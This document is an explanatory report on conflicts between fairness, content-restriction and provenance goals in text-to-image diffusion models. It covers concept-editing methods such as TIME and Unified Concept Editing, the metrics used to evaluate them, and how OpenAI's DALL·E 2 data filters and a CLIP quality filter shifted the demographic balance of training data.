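# Conflicts between fairness, content restriction and provenance goals in a single image-generation model

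## The three goals and where they act in an image generator

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into an image in many small steps, guided at each step by a text prompt. Researchers most often study the Stable Diffusion family because anyone can download its weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. Such models reproduce patterns in their training images, including some their developers do not want. Developers modify the models for fairness, content restriction and provenance.

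Debiasing means changing a model so that prompts that don't specify gender or ethnicity produce a chosen mix of people. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four generations of Stable Diffusion to generate 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations, and 76.4% of the images showed men. Even for the ten historically female occupations, such as nurse and hair stylist, 57.6% of the images showed men. A debiased model might instead split its pictures of judges evenly between men and women.

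Content restriction is any measure that stops a model from producing or returning unsafe images, such as those showing nudity or violence. For example, a company that offers a generator to schools will not want it to return nude images, whatever the pupils type.

Provenance goals concern two separate things: whose work an image imitates, and whether anyone can tell that a machine made it. A prompt can ask for art in the style of a living painter, and the result can be convincing. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023), 13 people saw five works by one artist plus a further image, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made the further image. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, about the same as genuine works by a similar artist (3.16), while the artist's own works averaged 3.85. Developers respond by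 suppressing named styles or by training only on permitted works. To make images traceable, they can add a watermark that a detector can find in the pixels, but even a perfect watermark does not stop an image from copying a living painter.

### From noise to picture

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the design behind Stable Diffusion. During training, an encoder compresses each image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, which drops detail the eye barely notices. The training program then adds random noise to the latent, sometimes a little and sometimes a lot, and the network has to predict that noise. Training minimizes the average of

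‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise, ε̂ the network's prediction, zₜ the latent at noise level t, and c the caption in numerical form.

Generation starts from a latent of pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the latent and the program subtracts part of it. After the last step, commonly around the 50th, a decoder turns the clean latent into pixels. If the prompt asks for a doctor, different starting noise gives a different doctor. Researchers can fix the starting noise with a number called the seed, then compare the pictures generated from it before and after a change to the model.

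The prompt enters through a text encoder, often the one from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. The encoder turns each word or word fragment into an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Cross-attention layers then carry the embeddings into the image. Two matrices, Wₖ and Wᵥ, convert each embedding c into a key, Wₖc, and a value, Wᵥc. Each region of the unfinished image supplies a query. The layer compares every query with every key, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

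softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Roughly, a word's key determines where in the picture the word has its effect, and its value determines what the word contributes there. The prompt "A photo of a doctor" does not mention gender, but the model can associate "doctor" with a man's face as well as a white coat.

One more device strengthens the prompt. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, with the prompt and without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

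ε̂(none) + s · [ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(none)]

A larger s ties the image more closely to the text. Engineers call this classifier-free guidance.

Many newer generators replace the older network with a transformer, or noise prediction with a related technique, flow matching. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, argue that bias enters these systems at the same points because they also combine a text encoder, a generating network and a compressed latent. An edit designed for the older cross-attention layers may still not work on the newer ones.

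### Five places to intervene

Developers can affect how an image generator responds to "a photo of a doctor" before anyone types the prompt, by choosing the training data. They can add pictures of women doctors, leave out unlicensed art or remove explicit images. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed explicit images and retrained the model, which took 150,000 hours of processor time. The new model still produced some nudity. On 4,703 test prompts, Gandikota and colleagues counted 417 images with exposed body parts, down from 796 with version 1.4. Balanced data may not be enough for fairness either. In *Bias Begets Bias*, Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) trained a diffusion model from scratch on balanced pictures of nurses and philosophers, but with prompt embeddings that placed "nurse" closer to "woman" and "philosopher" closer to "man". The model still produced mostly female nurses and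 mostly male philosophers.

After training, developers can edit the weights so that the model no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity or one artist's style. This is called concept erasure. A similar edit to Wₖ and Wᵥ can balance the genders of the people generated for "doctor", and Unified Concept Editing, a method from 2023, makes such edits for all three goals at once. Gandikota and colleagues found that cross-attention edits act mainly when the prompt contains the relevant words, so they suit the removal of a named artist's style. Nudity often appears when the prompt doesn't ask for it, so the researchers erased it by editing layers outside cross-attention.

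Safety guidance leaves the weights alone and steers each generation step away from unsafe content. In the version that Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, the network makes a third noise prediction from a list of unwanted concepts ("hate, harassment, violence" and so on), and the program subtracts a safety term γ:

ε̂(none) + s · [ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(none) − γ]

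The term γ points from the no-prompt prediction toward the unsafe one. It applies only to elements of the latent where the prompt leads in an unsafe direction, as determined by a threshold test. It usually starts only after several warm-up steps, so that the composition of the doctor's portrait has time to form. The strongest setting cut the share of inappropriate images on the test prompts from 39% to 9%.

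Developers can also intervene at the prompt, even without access to the model's weights. Software between the user and the model can change "a photo of a doctor" to "a photo of a female doctor" for half of such requests, delete a painter's name, or refuse the request. Smith and colleagues consider this approach a superficial patch because it leaves the model's own associations unchanged.

The last stage is the finished image. A separate classifier, called a safety checker, inspects the image and blocks it if it looks unsafe. Stable Diffusion's checker replaces blocked images with a black picture. A photo of a doctor examining an undressed patient could trigger it. Developers can also add a watermark at this stage. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can remove the checker, which is a major reason to edit the model's weights.

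### What counts as a conflict

Two goals conflict when a change made for one worsens the measured result for the other. For example, a nudity filter conflicts with debiasing if it halves the number of women among the generated doctors. If the filter only lets nudity through, it has failed at its own goal, which is not a conflict. Showing a conflict requires measuring the result for the other goal before and after the change. Conflicts can have three different causes.

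Edits can disturb each other because they share weights. Every embedding passes through the same Wₖ and Wᵥ, so an edit aimed at one word reaches others. Suppose a developer wants a matrix W to give the embedding a a new output v. The smallest change to W that achieves this also shifts the output for any other embedding b, by

(v − Wa) · (a·b)/(a·a)

The shift is zero only if the two embeddings are at right angles, and the embeddings of related words rarely are. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an edit that makes doctors female and also affects teachers.

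A model can also represent two concepts together. Schramowski and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images for each of 50 countries, with prompts such as "japanese body" and "nigerian body". More than 75% of the images for Japan contained nudity, compared with an average of 35% across countries. The training data had a similar bias. Of the 100 training images closest to "japanese body", 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across countries. Because of this overlap, an edit to reduce nudity may well alter pictures of Japanese people, but it need not harm them. Safety guidance reduced the figure for Japan to 12.0%, close to the new average of 9.25%, which improved both safety and fairness.

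Sometimes a model cannot satisfy all of its instructions. Smith and colleagues separate two common fairness targets, equal shares and real-world shares. Women make up 22% of surgeons in the US labor statistics that Gupta and Brown use, so a model that draws equal numbers of male and female surgeons cannot also match the real-world share. Fairness goals can also conflict with content restrictions. One system that Smith and colleagues describe answered a request for a photo of a person with bipolar disorder by citing its content policy. A developer who wants such people to appear and also wants that filter has to compromise on one of them. This kind of conflict became public in 2024, when Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers of the Second World War.

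The remedy depends on the cause of the conflict. A preserve set, the list of concepts that an edit must leave unchanged, can reduce interference between edits, but it cannot resolve a contradiction between instructions.

### How researchers measure the results

For debiasing, a common measure is the gender-ratio deviation:

|desired share − actual share| / desired share

A score of zero means the pictures match the target gender ratio exactly. With a target of one half, Gandikota and colleagues measured 0.78 for "doctor" in the original Stable Diffusion and 0.20 after Unified Concept Editing, so the rarer gender rose from about 11% of the pictures to about 40%.

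They used CLIP to assign the genders, and such automatic labels are unreliable. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, compared seven automatic detectors with human labels on 6,000 images. In about 12% of the images, the human annotators could not settle on a gender, often because the picture showed several people or nobody. CLIP tends to label such images anyway. A variant of CLIP meant to skip doubtful cases discarded 80.9% of the clear ones and overstated one model's bias by 26.95%. The categories are also crude, since the detectors can only choose "male" or "female". *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) points out that a generated doctor has an appearance but no gender identity for a label to match.

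Even an accurate gender count misses racial skew and differences in how a model portrays people. Of the four models that Gupta and Brown tested, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium produced the fewest men (70.1%) but the most white people (62.0%), so a developer tracking only gender would have seen only progress. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked two commercial generators for "a person" and close synonyms. Google's leaned female and OpenAI's leaned male, but more than 96% of the people were white in both. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, studied portrayal by using software trained on human attractiveness ratings to score faces from 27 generators. On both main measures, every generator produced higher-scoring faces when prompted for White people than when prompted for Black or Nigerian people. The White–Black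 gap was larger than in photographs of real people.

The usual test of content restriction generates images from the I2P prompts and checks them with NudeNet, an automatic nudity detector. I2P ("inappropriate image prompts") is a set of 4,703 real prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected from a public gallery by searching for themes such as violence, self-harm and sexual content. Only 1.5% of the prompts have toxic wording, so the set also tests for unsafe images that nobody plainly requested. Results from different papers are hard to compare because definitions of nudity vary. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia, while Gandikota and colleagues also counted other exposed body parts.

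NudeNet's error rates also differ for women and men. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) ran it on 3,173 artistic nudes, all of which they considered safe, and it flagged 8.3% of the female nudes and 5.5% of the male ones. Gandikota and colleagues, however, noticed extra false alarms for male genitalia. A more basic limit is that the test counts only nudity, so a model that could no longer draw people at all would get a perfect score.

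The remaining measures check whether a change has damaged the model in general. CLIP score is the similarity between CLIP's embedding of the prompt and its embedding of the image, and a higher score should mean a better match. But CLIP has gender associations of its own. *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning* (2023) reports gender bias in CLIP-based scores on more than half of the word lists tested. In *DebFilter* (2026), male-presenting images tended to score higher on a gender-neutral job prompt, while images debiased toward a female presentation scored higher once the prompt included the word "female". A successful debiasing edit can therefore lower the CLIP score, so a small drop after debiasing is weak evidence of damage. Kuchlous and colleagues warn that the measure can give unfair models higher scores.

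FID, the Fréchet Inception distance, compares a large set of generated images with a set of real ones. A network called Inception turns each image into 2,048 numbers, and FID measures how far apart the two clouds of numbers lie:

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where m₁ and m₂ are the means of the two clouds, C₁ and C₂ their covariances, and Tr the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Lower is better. Inception learned to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, and Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, note that these include "seat belt" and "bow tie" but no "person" or "face". On portraits, FID turned out to depend most on areas outside the face. Kabra and Balakrishnan (2023), in *F?D*, used pairs of synthetic faces that differed in a single feature and found a strong response to hats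 and very little to expression or skin texture. Blurring the eyes hardly changed the result. An edit could thus spoil faces with little effect on FID. The opposite error occurs as well: the strongest safety guidance worsened FID from 14.43 to 18.76, yet in Schramowski and colleagues' user study about 64% of judgments rated its images as good as the originals or better.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images at a time, again using a neural network's internal features. Researchers generate an image with the same prompt and seed before and after an edit, and a low LPIPS means that little has changed. This helps them check that an edit meant to block nudity has left landscapes alone. Images of people need more care, because LPIPS measures the size of a change, not its direction. It rises when debiasing turns a male doctor into a female one, as intended, and it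 can be zero for an edit that leaves every stereotype in place.

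## Editing one model for all three goals at once

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) uses a single calculation to change how a text-to-image model responds to many concepts. Gandikota and colleagues developed it in 2023 because earlier methods dealt with bias, copied styles and offensive images separately, while real generators have all three problems at once. They illustrated it with one edit that erases 100 artists' styles, debiases 35 professions and suppresses unsafe content. They also measured gender balance and nudity in a jointly edited model, which gives some direct evidence on whether the goals conflict.

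### TIME, the predecessor

UCE extends a simpler method called TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing). *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced TIME to change what a model assumes when a prompt leaves a detail unspecified. The developer supplies two prompts, such as "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses". The text encoder takes the surrounding words into account, so the embedding of "roses" in the second prompt carries some of the blueness. TIME then adjusts the cross-attention matrices Wₖ and Wᵥ so that "roses" in the first prompt gives nearly the same key and value as "roses" in the second prompt did before the edit.

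For either matrix, call the old version W₀. The new version W minimizes

Σ ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖²

where the cᵢ are the embeddings of the first prompt, and each target vᵢ* is the old matrix's output for the matching word in the second prompt. The last term adds up the squared changes to all the matrix's entries. A large λ keeps the matrix close to its old values, and a small λ lets the edit take full effect. No training is necessary, because the problem has an exact solution:

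W = (Σ vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + λW₀)(Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the calculation changes 2.2% of the diffusion model's weights and takes about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

λ restrains every direction in the embedding space equally, so a developer who wants blue roses cannot specify that poppies should stay red. Orgad and colleagues tested 104 edits, each with related prompts that should change and neighboring prompts that should not. After an edit to make dogs green, for example, "a puppy" should give a green puppy but "a cat" should look as before. The change carried over in 69% of the images for related prompts. For neighboring prompts, the share of correct images fell from 90% to 68%. When the researchers combined 82 edits in one calculation, that share was 47%.

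Debiasing had the same problem. The researchers chose a separate λ for each of 35 professions, ranging from 0.01 for "housekeeper" to 1,000,000 for "clerk". When they edited one profession at a time, the average gender-ratio deviation fell from 0.57 to 0.28. When they edited all of them together under a single λ, it fell only to 0.48. An edit that produced more female software developers also produced more female CEOs, and such spillovers tended to be stronger between professions with the same stereotypical gender. One spillover may be welcome, but many edits in the same direction can overshoot. Women made up 85% of the teachers in the original model's images and 25% after the joint edit.

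The edits affected explicit requests much less. After edits toward men, a prompt for "a female" member of the profession still produced a woman 99.7% of the time.

### How UCE protects chosen concepts

UCE adds a preserve set, P, alongside the set of concepts to edit, E. The new matrix minimizes

Σ(i in E) ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ(j in P) ‖Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ‖²

The first sum measures how far the edited concepts are from their targets, and the second how far the preserved concepts have moved from their old outputs. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

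W (Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ cⱼcⱼᵀ) = Σ vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ

and multiplying by the inverse of the bracket on the left gives the solution:

W = (Σ vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ)(Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse exists only if the embeddings in E and P together span the whole embedding space, which has 768 dimensions in Stable Diffusion 1.4. A short list of concepts cannot span that space, so Gandikota and colleagues also preserve one artificial vector along each coordinate axis. If a developer preserves only these axis vectors, weighted by λ, the formula reduces to TIME.

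All three goals use this formula. Only the target v* differs:

| Goal | Example | Target for the edited concept |
|---|---|---|
| Erase a style | "Kelly McKernan" | W₀c(art), the old output for the word "art" |
| Moderate unsafe content | "nudity" | W₀c(empty), the old output for an empty prompt |
| Debias a profession | "doctor" | W₀[c + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …] |

In the last row, the a's are the embeddings of attributes such as "male" and "female", and the α's set the weight of each attribute. The edits give an artist's name the same effect as the word "art", and they give "nudity" no effect.

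The targets for styles and nudity are known from the start. Debiasing is harder, because the right amount of "female" to add to "doctor" depends on the model and on every other edit. UCE finds it by trial:

1. The program generates sample images for each profession on the edit list, and CLIP labels the genders.
2. If a profession is within five percentage points of the desired shares, the program moves it to the preserve set.
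3. For each remaining profession, it sets the α's in proportion to the gap that is left.
4. It recalculates Wₖ and Wᵥ and starts again, until the edit list is empty.

Both the preserve set and the loop seem to help. In Gandikota and colleagues' comparison, the original model had an average gender-ratio deviation of 0.67. TIME lowered it to 0.44, TIME with a preserve set to 0.31, and UCE to 0.22.

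Once a profession is in the preserve set, however, the loop stops generating sample images for it. The formula keeps its output only approximately constant, so later changes can go undetected. This may explain why some professions became less balanced after UCE. "Counselor" started out almost balanced, with a deviation of 0.06, and probably entered the preserve set early. After UCE its deviation was 0.40, roughly a 70–30 split. "Writer" went from 0.15 to 0.31 and "clerk" from 0.10 to 0.23. TIME did worse on all three (0.74 for "counselor"), so UCE reduced the interference between professions but didn't eliminate it. CLIP both guides the loop and scores the result, so a consistent labeling error could also go unnoticed.

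### A worked example

A two-dimensional example with illustrative numbers shows what a preserve set can and cannot do. The old matrix is the identity, so each concept's output initially equals its embedding. "Nudity" is (1, 0), "woman" is (0.6, 0.8), and a third concept, "swimmer", is (0.8, 0.6). The developer wants to map "nudity" to (0, 0).

With TIME and λ = 1, the first bracket in the solution is the identity, and the second is a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The new matrix therefore halves the first coordinate of every vector and leaves the second unchanged. "Woman" moves to (0.3, 0.8), although it was not a target of the edit, and "nudity" is only halved. A smaller λ would remove more of "nudity" but also more of "woman".

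Now suppose the developer uses UCE and preserves "woman". The new matrix has to send (1, 0) to zero and (0.6, 0.8) to itself. In two dimensions only one matrix does both:

W = [0, 0.75; 0, 1]

with the semicolon separating the rows. "Woman" is safe. But the matrix sends "swimmer" to (0.75 × 0.6, 0.6) = (0.45, 0.6), so it loses 44% of its first coordinate.

| Concept | Before | TIME, λ = 1 | UCE, preserving "woman" |
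|---|---|---|---|
| "nudity" | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) |
| "woman" | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| "swimmer" | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.45, 0.6) |

Preservation in UCE is a matter of degree. Preserving "woman" gives "swimmer" some protection. If the developer had removed "nudity" completely and preserved nothing, "swimmer" would have ended at (0, 0.6). The example also omits the axis vectors that UCE adds to make the inverse exist. With those at full weight, "woman" would move to about (0.44, 0.8) and "nudity" would fall only to about (0.55, 0).

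A real embedding space has far more dimensions, and unrelated concepts can be nearly at right angles. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object one at a time, including French horns and garbage trucks, without naming any others to preserve. On average, an image classifier's accuracy on the erased object fell from 78.2% to 2.6%, while its accuracy on the other nine rose slightly to 79.8%. Related concepts remain difficult. *HOSE* (2026), which proposes a newer erasure method, cautions that related concepts may share directions and interact when a developer erases them together. *RASteer* (2026) describes the same problem in methods that steer generation without changing the weights. If these methods model only the concept to remove, they also suppress wanted concepts that share its directions. A developer who removes nudity therefore has to consider the effect on images of swimmers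 as well as images of women.

### The joint test

Gandikota and colleagues compared a jointly edited model with models each edited for one goal. They measured gender balance with the professions from WinoBias, a standard test set. They measured nudity with the I2P prompts and NudeNet.

| Model | Gender-ratio deviation | Reduction in nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 0.67 | – |
| UCE, debiasing only | 0.22 | – |
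| UCE, nudity only | – | 49% |
| UCE, all three goals | 0.27 | 58% |
| ESD-u | – | 64% |

ESD-u is an earlier erasure method that retrains layers outside cross-attention.

The joint edit was slightly less fair than debiasing alone, with an average deviation of 0.27 against 0.22. With a target of one half, this means that the rarer gender made up 36.5% of the images on average, down from 39%. It made up 16.5% in the original model, so most of the improvement survived. The joint model was better balanced than the model that was only debiased for "doctor" (0.09 against 0.20) and "analyst" (0.03 against 0.20), but worse for "cook" (0.14 against 0.03).

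Nudity, however, fell further in the joint model than after the nudity edit alone. One possible reason is that the erased styles included those of artists known for nudes, but the researchers did not test this. The joint model still removed less nudity than ESD-u, but ESD-u changes the images more, with an LPIPS of 0.23 compared with 0.12 for UCE's nudity edit.

The test found a small conflict in one direction and a small benefit in the other. It cannot show which edit weakened the debiasing by 0.05, because the style and nudity edits were applied together. Separating their effects would require comparing models with debiasing alone, debiasing plus the style edits, debiasing plus the nudity edit, and all three. The table also lacks a figure for gender balance after the nudity edit alone, which would show directly whether content restriction harms fairness.

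The joint test also gives no score for style erasure, the third goal. It doesn't break down the nudity results by group, so the 58% could reflect clothed women or just fewer women. "Fairness" here means a balance between two genders. The researchers did edit professions for racial balance in a separate experiment, but they judged those images by eye because they considered automatic racial labels too unreliable.

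### How far the edits can go

There is a limit to how many artists UCE can erase. Gandikota and colleagues started with 1,000 artists, erased some of them and put all the others in the preserve set. They then tested the model on ordinary captions from COCO, a standard image collection:

| Artists erased | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.49 | 31.32 | – |
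| 10 | 15.56 | 31.48 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 15.10 | 31.22 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 15.09 | 30.08 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.48 | 16.79 | 0.47 |

Image quality stays steady through 100 erasures but has collapsed by 500. In a separate set of examples, unerased styles began to change visibly after 300 erasures. The LPIPS column shows a change before quality drops, since at 100 erasures the same prompt and seed already produce a noticeably different picture. Erasure can also damage faces while FID stays steady.

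The researchers suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities. The shrinking preserve set may also contribute, because each additional erasure in this experiment removes one artist from it, leaving it empty at 1,000 erasures. In another experiment, they erased only ten artists and varied the number preserved, and other styles stayed almost unchanged only when they preserved at least 500. Whatever the cause, UCE could not protect every artist who might want it, since Stable Diffusion can imitate more than 1,800. The researchers tested only style edits, so the limit could be lower when the same matrices also hold debiasing and nudity edits.

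Debiasing is also limited because attributes carry biases of their own. Gandikota and colleagues generated 100 images of "a black person", and 48% were male. For "a native american person", 96% were male. UCE debiases a profession by adding attribute embeddings to it, so an edit that produces more Native American doctors may also produce more men. For example, if a fifth of the doctors were Native American, 96% of them male, and the other doctors were split evenly between men and women, 59% of all the doctors would be men. Racial balance would have improved while gender balance worsened, although both are part of the fairness goal.

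One remedy is to set the targets for both attributes together. *FairGen* (2024) used a different debiasing method to aim for equal shares of each gender and race at once. It reached a bias score of 0.047, compared with 0.130 for the competing method H Guidance (lower is better). Joint targets address the biases a developer lists, but they do not cover every word a user might type.

Ordinary adjectives can bring a bias back. In Gandikota and colleagues' images, "person" gave 50% men and "successful person" gave 88%. *Plug-and-Play Interpretable Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (Azam and Akhtar, 2025) reports results for UCE on profession prompts worded to trigger stereotypes. The gender deviation for "nurse" rises from 0.39 on plain prompts to 0.84 on these prompts. For "receptionist" it rises from 0.38 to 0.96, almost the same as in the unedited model (0.98). On the triggering prompts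 for "nurse", UCE also has a higher racial deviation than the unedited model, 0.79 compared with 0.39. A developer who tests only "a photo of a nurse" would miss these biases. A likely cause is that the text encoder gives "nurse" a different embedding in each context, while the edit fits the embedding from a plain prompt.

### Tests on newer models

The joint test used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model whose architecture differs from that of newer generators. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) adapted UCE to several newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. They used prompts that named the removed concept and measured how often a vision-language model did not recognize it in the resulting images. For objects, the rate was 84% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 87% on Flux.

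Styles were harder to remove, with scores of 62% and 67%. Unedited Flux would already score about 68%, because the vision-language model recognized the requested style in only 32% of its images. On that evidence, UCE removed objects from Flux but not styles.

UCE did reduce nudity on Flux, cutting NudeNet's detections on the I2P prompts from 605 to 173, although FID worsened from 21.32 to 30.71. Kumar and colleagues also give a partial breakdown by sex, which the 2023 joint test lacked. Detections fell by similar proportions in the female category (76%, from 161 to 39) and the male category (68%, from 38 to 12). These figures count nudity detections, so they do not show how many women and men remain in the pictures.

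When Kumar and colleagues removed up to ten styles one after another, UCE's combined score for removal and retention dropped sharply, because each edit to the weights added to the errors of the previous one. Removing the same number in a single calculation did less damage. A company that first debiases its model, then blocks nudity and later removes an artist on request would be using the riskier sequential method. The study's main comparisons cover styles, objects and nudity, but not gender balance.

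In *RespoDiff*, Sreelatha, Nag and colleagues (2025) addressed a different pair of goals, fairness and safety, by adding small modules. They reduced gender deviation from 0.72 to 0.26 on SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.4, and cut the share of inappropriate images from 27% to 16% on version 1.4. They trained and measured the fairness and safety modules separately, so these figures do not show how the two behave together. Azam and Akhtar also tested fairness and safety separately, and on the old version 1.4.

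*GEM* (2026) addresses the other pair, removing unsafe content and rights-protected concepts from Flux, again evaluating each separately. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) applies one method to explicit, violent and proprietary content on newer transformer models. It reports that female nudity is over-represented among the unsafe images, and calls for checks on whether safety measures preserve or amplify such biases. Older models are still common in this research. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) ran its main experiments on version 1.4 and tested newer models only for nudity removal.

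None of these later studies edits a single model for all three goals and then measures all three. *Pristine Models* (2026) lists MACE, SPEED and ScaPre as larger-scale successors to the editing methods TIME and UCE. The benchmark *T2ISafety* (2025) already covers part of the measurement by scoring image generators on fairness, toxicity and privacy, but it has no test for copied styles. A new joint test should measure racial as well as gender bias. SDXL-Lightning, a faster version of SDXL, scored a nearly perfect 0.023 on gender (lower is better) but 0.765 on race, where SDXL scored 0.288.

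## Content filters that remove some groups more than others

Unified Concept Editing changes a trained model's weights. A content filter is a cruder tool that discards whole images from either the training data or the model's output. A filter that discards more pictures of women than of men shifts the gender balance, even if its designers never thought about gender.

### How DALL·E 2's safety filters removed women

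OpenAI gave a clear account of this problem in DALL·E 2, an image generator it released in 2022. The model learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images, and OpenAI wanted to remove violent and sexual ones before training. For each category, staff wrote a specification, gathered a few hundred examples and counterexamples, and trained a classifier. People then labeled images the classifier had flagged to identify false positives. To find unsafe images the classifier had missed, OpenAI searched for images similar to known misses.

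OpenAI set the classifiers to miss as little prohibited content as possible, even though this meant many false alarms. It reasoned that it is easier to teach a model something new later than to make it forget something. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate the content policy.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with identical settings, one on the full data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit and violent imagery, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more images of men than women, and the filtered model generated almost exclusively images of men.

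The filters used only the images, but OpenAI could count words in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have gone from 50% to 47.8% of their combined total. That shift seems too small to explain the change in the CEO pictures by itself. Perhaps the filters removed far more women in some contexts than in others, or the model amplified the imbalance in its data. OpenAI gives no gender counts for the CEO images, so the size of that change is uncertain.

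OpenAI proposed two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often than men, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have been biased, either in how they worked or in how OpenAI had defined the categories. OpenAI didn't measure how much each cause contributed.

### Reweighting the images that remain

To correct for this, OpenAI gave more weight during training to the remaining images of the kinds its filters had removed most. It gave the example of a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, the remaining images are two-thirds cats and one-third dogs. Counting every dog twice during training restores the balance.

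Real images have no such convenient labels. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier on equal samples from the unfiltered and filtered datasets, to estimate which dataset an image came from. Each image's weight is

P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In the pet example, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data. The probability that a dog image came from the unfiltered data is therefore (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, and its weight is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The same calculation gives a cat image a weight of 0.75, so a dog image counts twice as much as a cat image.

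This works only if the classifier is fairly weak. A perfect classifier would learn the filter's exact rule and give every remaining image the same weight. The pet filter keeps 37.5% of all images, so that weight would be 0.375 for cats and dogs alike, and the imbalance would remain. OpenAI used a simple linear classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which could recognize broad categories but not the exact rule.

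After fine-tuning with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples where OpenAI had noticed bias. The reductions for the two caption words shrank to 1% and −1% (a slight increase). OpenAI's post lists the words in an inconsistent order, so it isn't clear which figure is for "woman".

Reweighting undoes only the bias that the filter added. The unfiltered model already tended to depict CEOs as men, a problem that OpenAI later addressed with a separate technique applied to the prompt. Reweighting also can't restore the variety of the removed images, since it only gives more weight to those that remain.

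### Removing duplicates to prevent copying

OpenAI also cut the data to meet a provenance goal, because its earlier models sometimes reproduced training images exactly. In a test with 50,000 prompts from the training data, staff found a few hundred copies. Most were simple graphics with many near-duplicates in the data, such as the same clock showing different times. OpenAI grouped similar images and kept one from each group, which removed almost a quarter of the dataset. A model trained on the remaining data produced no copies in the same test, and human evaluators slightly preferred its images.

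Deduplication removed almost five times as much data as the safety filters, but OpenAI reports no demographic check of this step. It may have reduced the share of any group that appears more often in near-identical pictures, such as stock photos. Counting caption words would have been an easy first test, since the count for the safety filters took only a few minutes.

### A quality filter can have the same effect

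Dataset builders also filter for quality, because many captions on the web do not describe their images. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited this step in DataComp, a public benchmark for building training datasets. DataComp's raw collection, CommonPool, holds 12.8 billion image–caption pairs that have already passed a filter for explicit content. CLIP then scores how well each caption matches its image, and only the top 30% of pairs remain. LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training data, went through a similar CLIP filter.

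The researchers repeated the filtering on a smaller version with 12.8 million pairs. They used Amazon's face-analysis software to label gender in about 11,000 images that each showed a single face. The share of faces labeled female fell from 41.3% before filtering to 37.9% afterward.

The researchers estimated ethnicity from CLIP's own embeddings by comparing each face with photographs of people who had stated their race. Images labeled Asian passed the filter least often, followed by those labeled White, Latino and Black, so the filter did not simply favor the White majority, which made up 66.8% of the faces. Images of Black men passed more often (35%) than images of Black women (29%). Among the youngest people, girls' images passed more often than boys', but above the age of 20, men's images passed more often than women's.

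Captions that mentioned LGBTQ+ identities passed the CLIP filter less often than captions with other identity terms, although CLIP was never trained as a toxicity detector. Data from Western countries passed more often than data from elsewhere. Hong and colleagues caution that these are correlations. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful captions, and the software that assigned the labels makes mistakes.

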